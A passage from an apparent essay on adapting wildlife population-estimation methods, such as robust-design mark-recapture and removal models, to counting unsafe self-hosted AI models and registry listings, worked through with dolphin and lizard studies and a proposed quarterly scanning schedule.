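The seasonal estimates also depended on which dolphins Hupman and colleagues considered recognisable. For spring 2013, they estimated 5,304 dolphins using only highly distinctive fins and 8,632 when they added less distinctive ones. They preferred the lower series of estimates. The 95% intervals around the two numbers are far apart, so the choice of which fins to include affected the estimate more than sampling error did.

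Researchers do not always have to plan a robust design in advance. Dulau, Estrade and Fayan (2017), in *Identifying key demographic parameters of a small island–associated population*, applied it to existing surveys of dolphins off the island of Réunion. They had surveyed year-round for six years, averaging about 26 surveys a month from June to October. Statistical tests found no sign that dolphins had entered or left during those five months, so the team used each year as a primary period and each month as a secondary sample.

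Dulau and colleagues estimated that there were 44.87 dolphins with distinctive fins off the west coast. About 70% of dolphins there had such fins, which gives 64.1 animals in all. Random absence was 9.8%, so the population of the whole island was 64.1 / (1 − 0.098), or about 71. A Markovian model fitted almost as well, so they acknowledge that the extrapolation may be slightly biased.

Researchers can also relax the assumption of closure. For *Quantifying the abundance and survival rates of island-associated spinner dolphins*, McPherson, Badger and colleagues (2024) surveyed a coast of Oʻahu, Hawaii, on six days over about two weeks in each of eight seasons. Because spinner dolphins can travel far in a day, the team used an "open" robust design, which allows for animals entering and leaving between secondary samples. They estimated 140 to 373 dolphins per season and, using a separate model,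 a superpopulation of 633 over the two years.

### When the auditor removes what it finds

Moderators usually delete the unsafe listings they find, so nobody can find them again. Ecologists have a similar problem when they trap an invasive species or clear protected animals from a building site, so they use a removal model, which estimates the total from how quickly the catch falls. If three equally thorough sweeps remove 100, 50 and 25 listings, each has found half of what was left, so there were 200 at the start and 25 remain.

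The calculation fails if some listings are temporarily unavailable. If a publisher made 50 unsafe listings private during all three sweeps and published them again afterwards, the catches would fall just as they would if those listings didn't exist. Zhou, McCrea and colleagues (2018), in *Removal models accounting for temporary emigration*, studied this problem for lizards, which can hide underground for long periods. The simplest model with random absence and constant rates could separate the chance of being present from the chance of capture with two samples per period, but not with one.

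A population can keep growing even when many animals are removed. Trappers in South Florida had removed more than 6,000 large invasive lizards called tegus by the end of 2018. In *Open removal models with temporary emigration and population dynamics*, Udell, Martin and colleagues (2022) estimated that the superpopulation was still growing in two of three management areas. It appeared to decline only in the area with the most traps for its size and the least immigration. They also warn that the catch can change because trappers miss animals, because animals are temporarily absent or because the population has changed, and that removal data alone often can't separate all three.

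### Methods that need a distance

Distance sampling counts animals without marking them. An observer walks along randomly placed lines and records how far each animal is from the line. The method assumes that the observer sees every animal on the line and a smaller share of those farther away. If the observer sees 60 animals in a strip and the fall in sightings with distance implies a 60% average chance of detection, the strip held about 100. Random placement is essential because it makes animals equally common at every distance, so any fall in sightings must be due to detection. An auditor might try to use a listing's rank in search results as its distance. But unsafe listings could be rarer or more common on later pages, and the auditor could not distinguish that from a failure to find them.

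Spatial capture-recapture uses traps or cameras at known locations. It assumes that each animal has a centre of activity and that a trap is less likely to catch animals whose centres are farther away. Captures of one animal at several traps show how far it ranges, which lets the method estimate the number of animals per square kilometre. An AI model listed on two websites has no position between them comparable to an animal's position between traps, and the chance that a scanner finds a server does not fall steadily as the gap between their network addresses grows. Zhou and colleagues similarly rejected an existing spatial model of temporary absence because it can't use removal data that lack locations.

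### Translating the assumptions to AI deployments

Mark-recapture models require a way to recognise a deployment when it is sampled again, but not distance measurements. Applying these models to AI deployments is still reasoning by analogy, and their success with dolphins is not evidence that their assumptions hold for servers.

In ecologists' terms, an endpoint that goes offline and returns is a temporary emigrant. If scans run only on weekdays, they will never detect a server that a hobbyist runs only at weekends, and the estimates will omit it. Scanning at different times of day and on different days of the week would help.

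A renamed re-upload, or a server that moves to a new address, is a **lost mark**. Suppose a fifth of the surviving servers in the four-scan example change address each month. The estimate of 250 live addresses would still be correct, because every move removes one address and adds another. But the other estimates would be accurate only for addresses, not for deployments. Apparent survival would fall from 80% to 64%, apparent monthly arrivals would rise from 50 to 90, and the superpopulation would grow from 400 to 520.

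Losing marks within a primary period makes the population estimate too high because it reduces the overlap between scans, just as missed matches reduce the overlap between two lists.

Hupman and colleagues reduced this risk by using a second feature to identify dolphins. The nicks had changed on 16% of the dolphins they photographed again, but most dolphins also had recognisable fin pigmentation. An auditor could similarly combine the address with a hash of the model's files, a security certificate or a characteristic pattern of answers. Each of these can also fail. For example, thousands of separate servers may run identical files, so their hashes would match.

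A **trap response** is a change in behaviour caused by capture. For example, an operator who notices a scan may block the auditor. Suppose the first scan finds 40 of 80 online servers, and half of those 40 then block further visits. If a second scan finds half of the 60 servers still open, it will find 10 from the first scan and 20 new ones. The two-list estimate is then 40 × 30 / 10 = 120, which is 50% too high.

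With three scans, the auditor can ignore repeat finds and use only the number of new servers in each: 40, then 20, then 10. The removal calculation then gives the correct total of 80. Apparent trap responses can have other causes. In tests, the Hauraki Gulf dolphins appeared harder to photograph a second time, but Hupman and colleagues thought incomplete coverage of the area was a more likely reason than fear of boats.

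If a publisher makes a model safer after a test, this does not affect the population count, but the tested servers stop being representative, as in a fixed panel. The auditor can check for this by comparing previously tested servers with newly found ones of similar age and type. Withholding results from publishers until the end of each primary period would keep the effect out of that period's estimate, but would leave unsafe models online for a few more days.

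The study area also has to stay the same. Dulau and colleagues left out their surveys of Réunion's east coast because they had not covered it every year. If an auditor begins scanning extra ports in the third quarter, servers that have been running on those ports for years will look like new arrivals.

### A quarterly schedule

An audit of self-hosted models could run three scans in one week of each quarter, for instance on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The quarters are the primary periods and the three scans are the secondary samples. The quantities in the model would then have these meanings:

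| Quantity | Meaning in the audit |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that one scan finds a server that is online |
| *p*\* | Chance that at least one of the week's three scans finds it |
| *N* | Servers online that week, including those that every scan missed |
| φ | Chance that a server still exists under the same mark a quarter later, online or offline |
| γ″ | Chance that a surviving server is offline this quarter if it was online last quarter |
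| γ′ | Chance that a surviving server is offline this quarter if it was offline last quarter |
| Entries | Servers that are new since last quarter, as opposed to returning ones |

To estimate prevalence, the auditor would test every server that the scans find and fit the model separately to the unsafe and safe ones. Suppose a week's scans find 61 unsafe servers and 351 safe ones, so 15% of those found are unsafe. If each scan finds only 20% of the unsafe servers online but 60% of the safe ones, *p*\* is 48.8% for unsafe servers and 93.6% for safe ones. The corrected totals are 125 unsafe servers and 375 safe ones, so the estimated prevalence is 25%.

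This requires a clear definition of capture, which here means finding the server. The safety test comes afterwards. If the auditor counted a server as captured only when it broke a rule, a test that failed to detect a violation would look like a missed server, and a server whose model had been repaired would look like one that had left. Under either definition, errors in the safety test would need a separate correction.

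A week may be too long to treat the population as closed. In Xu and colleagues' daily scans, about 6% of live Ollama addresses disappeared each day. If those losses were spread evenly, about a fifth of Monday's addresses would be gone by Friday, and the closed-population estimate would be too high, as it is when animals lose their marks. Running three scans within 24 hours would reduce the problem but miss any server that was off all day. An open robust design like McPherson and colleagues' would allow scans across the full week but require estimating more quantities. The ClawHub registry lost only about 0.1% of its listings a day in the summer of 2026, so its population would be nearly closed over a week, except for malicious listings that moderators remove within days.

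One year of this schedule would give little information about Markovian absence. The auditor knows of no absent servers until the second quarter, so the third is the first in which one can either return or stay away. Zhou and colleagues describe a common remedy, assuming that the last two sets of movement rates are equal, but with only four quarters the estimates would depend heavily on that assumption. A team that already scans every day could follow the Réunion example and group its past scans into primary periods, after checking which stretches were close enough to closed.
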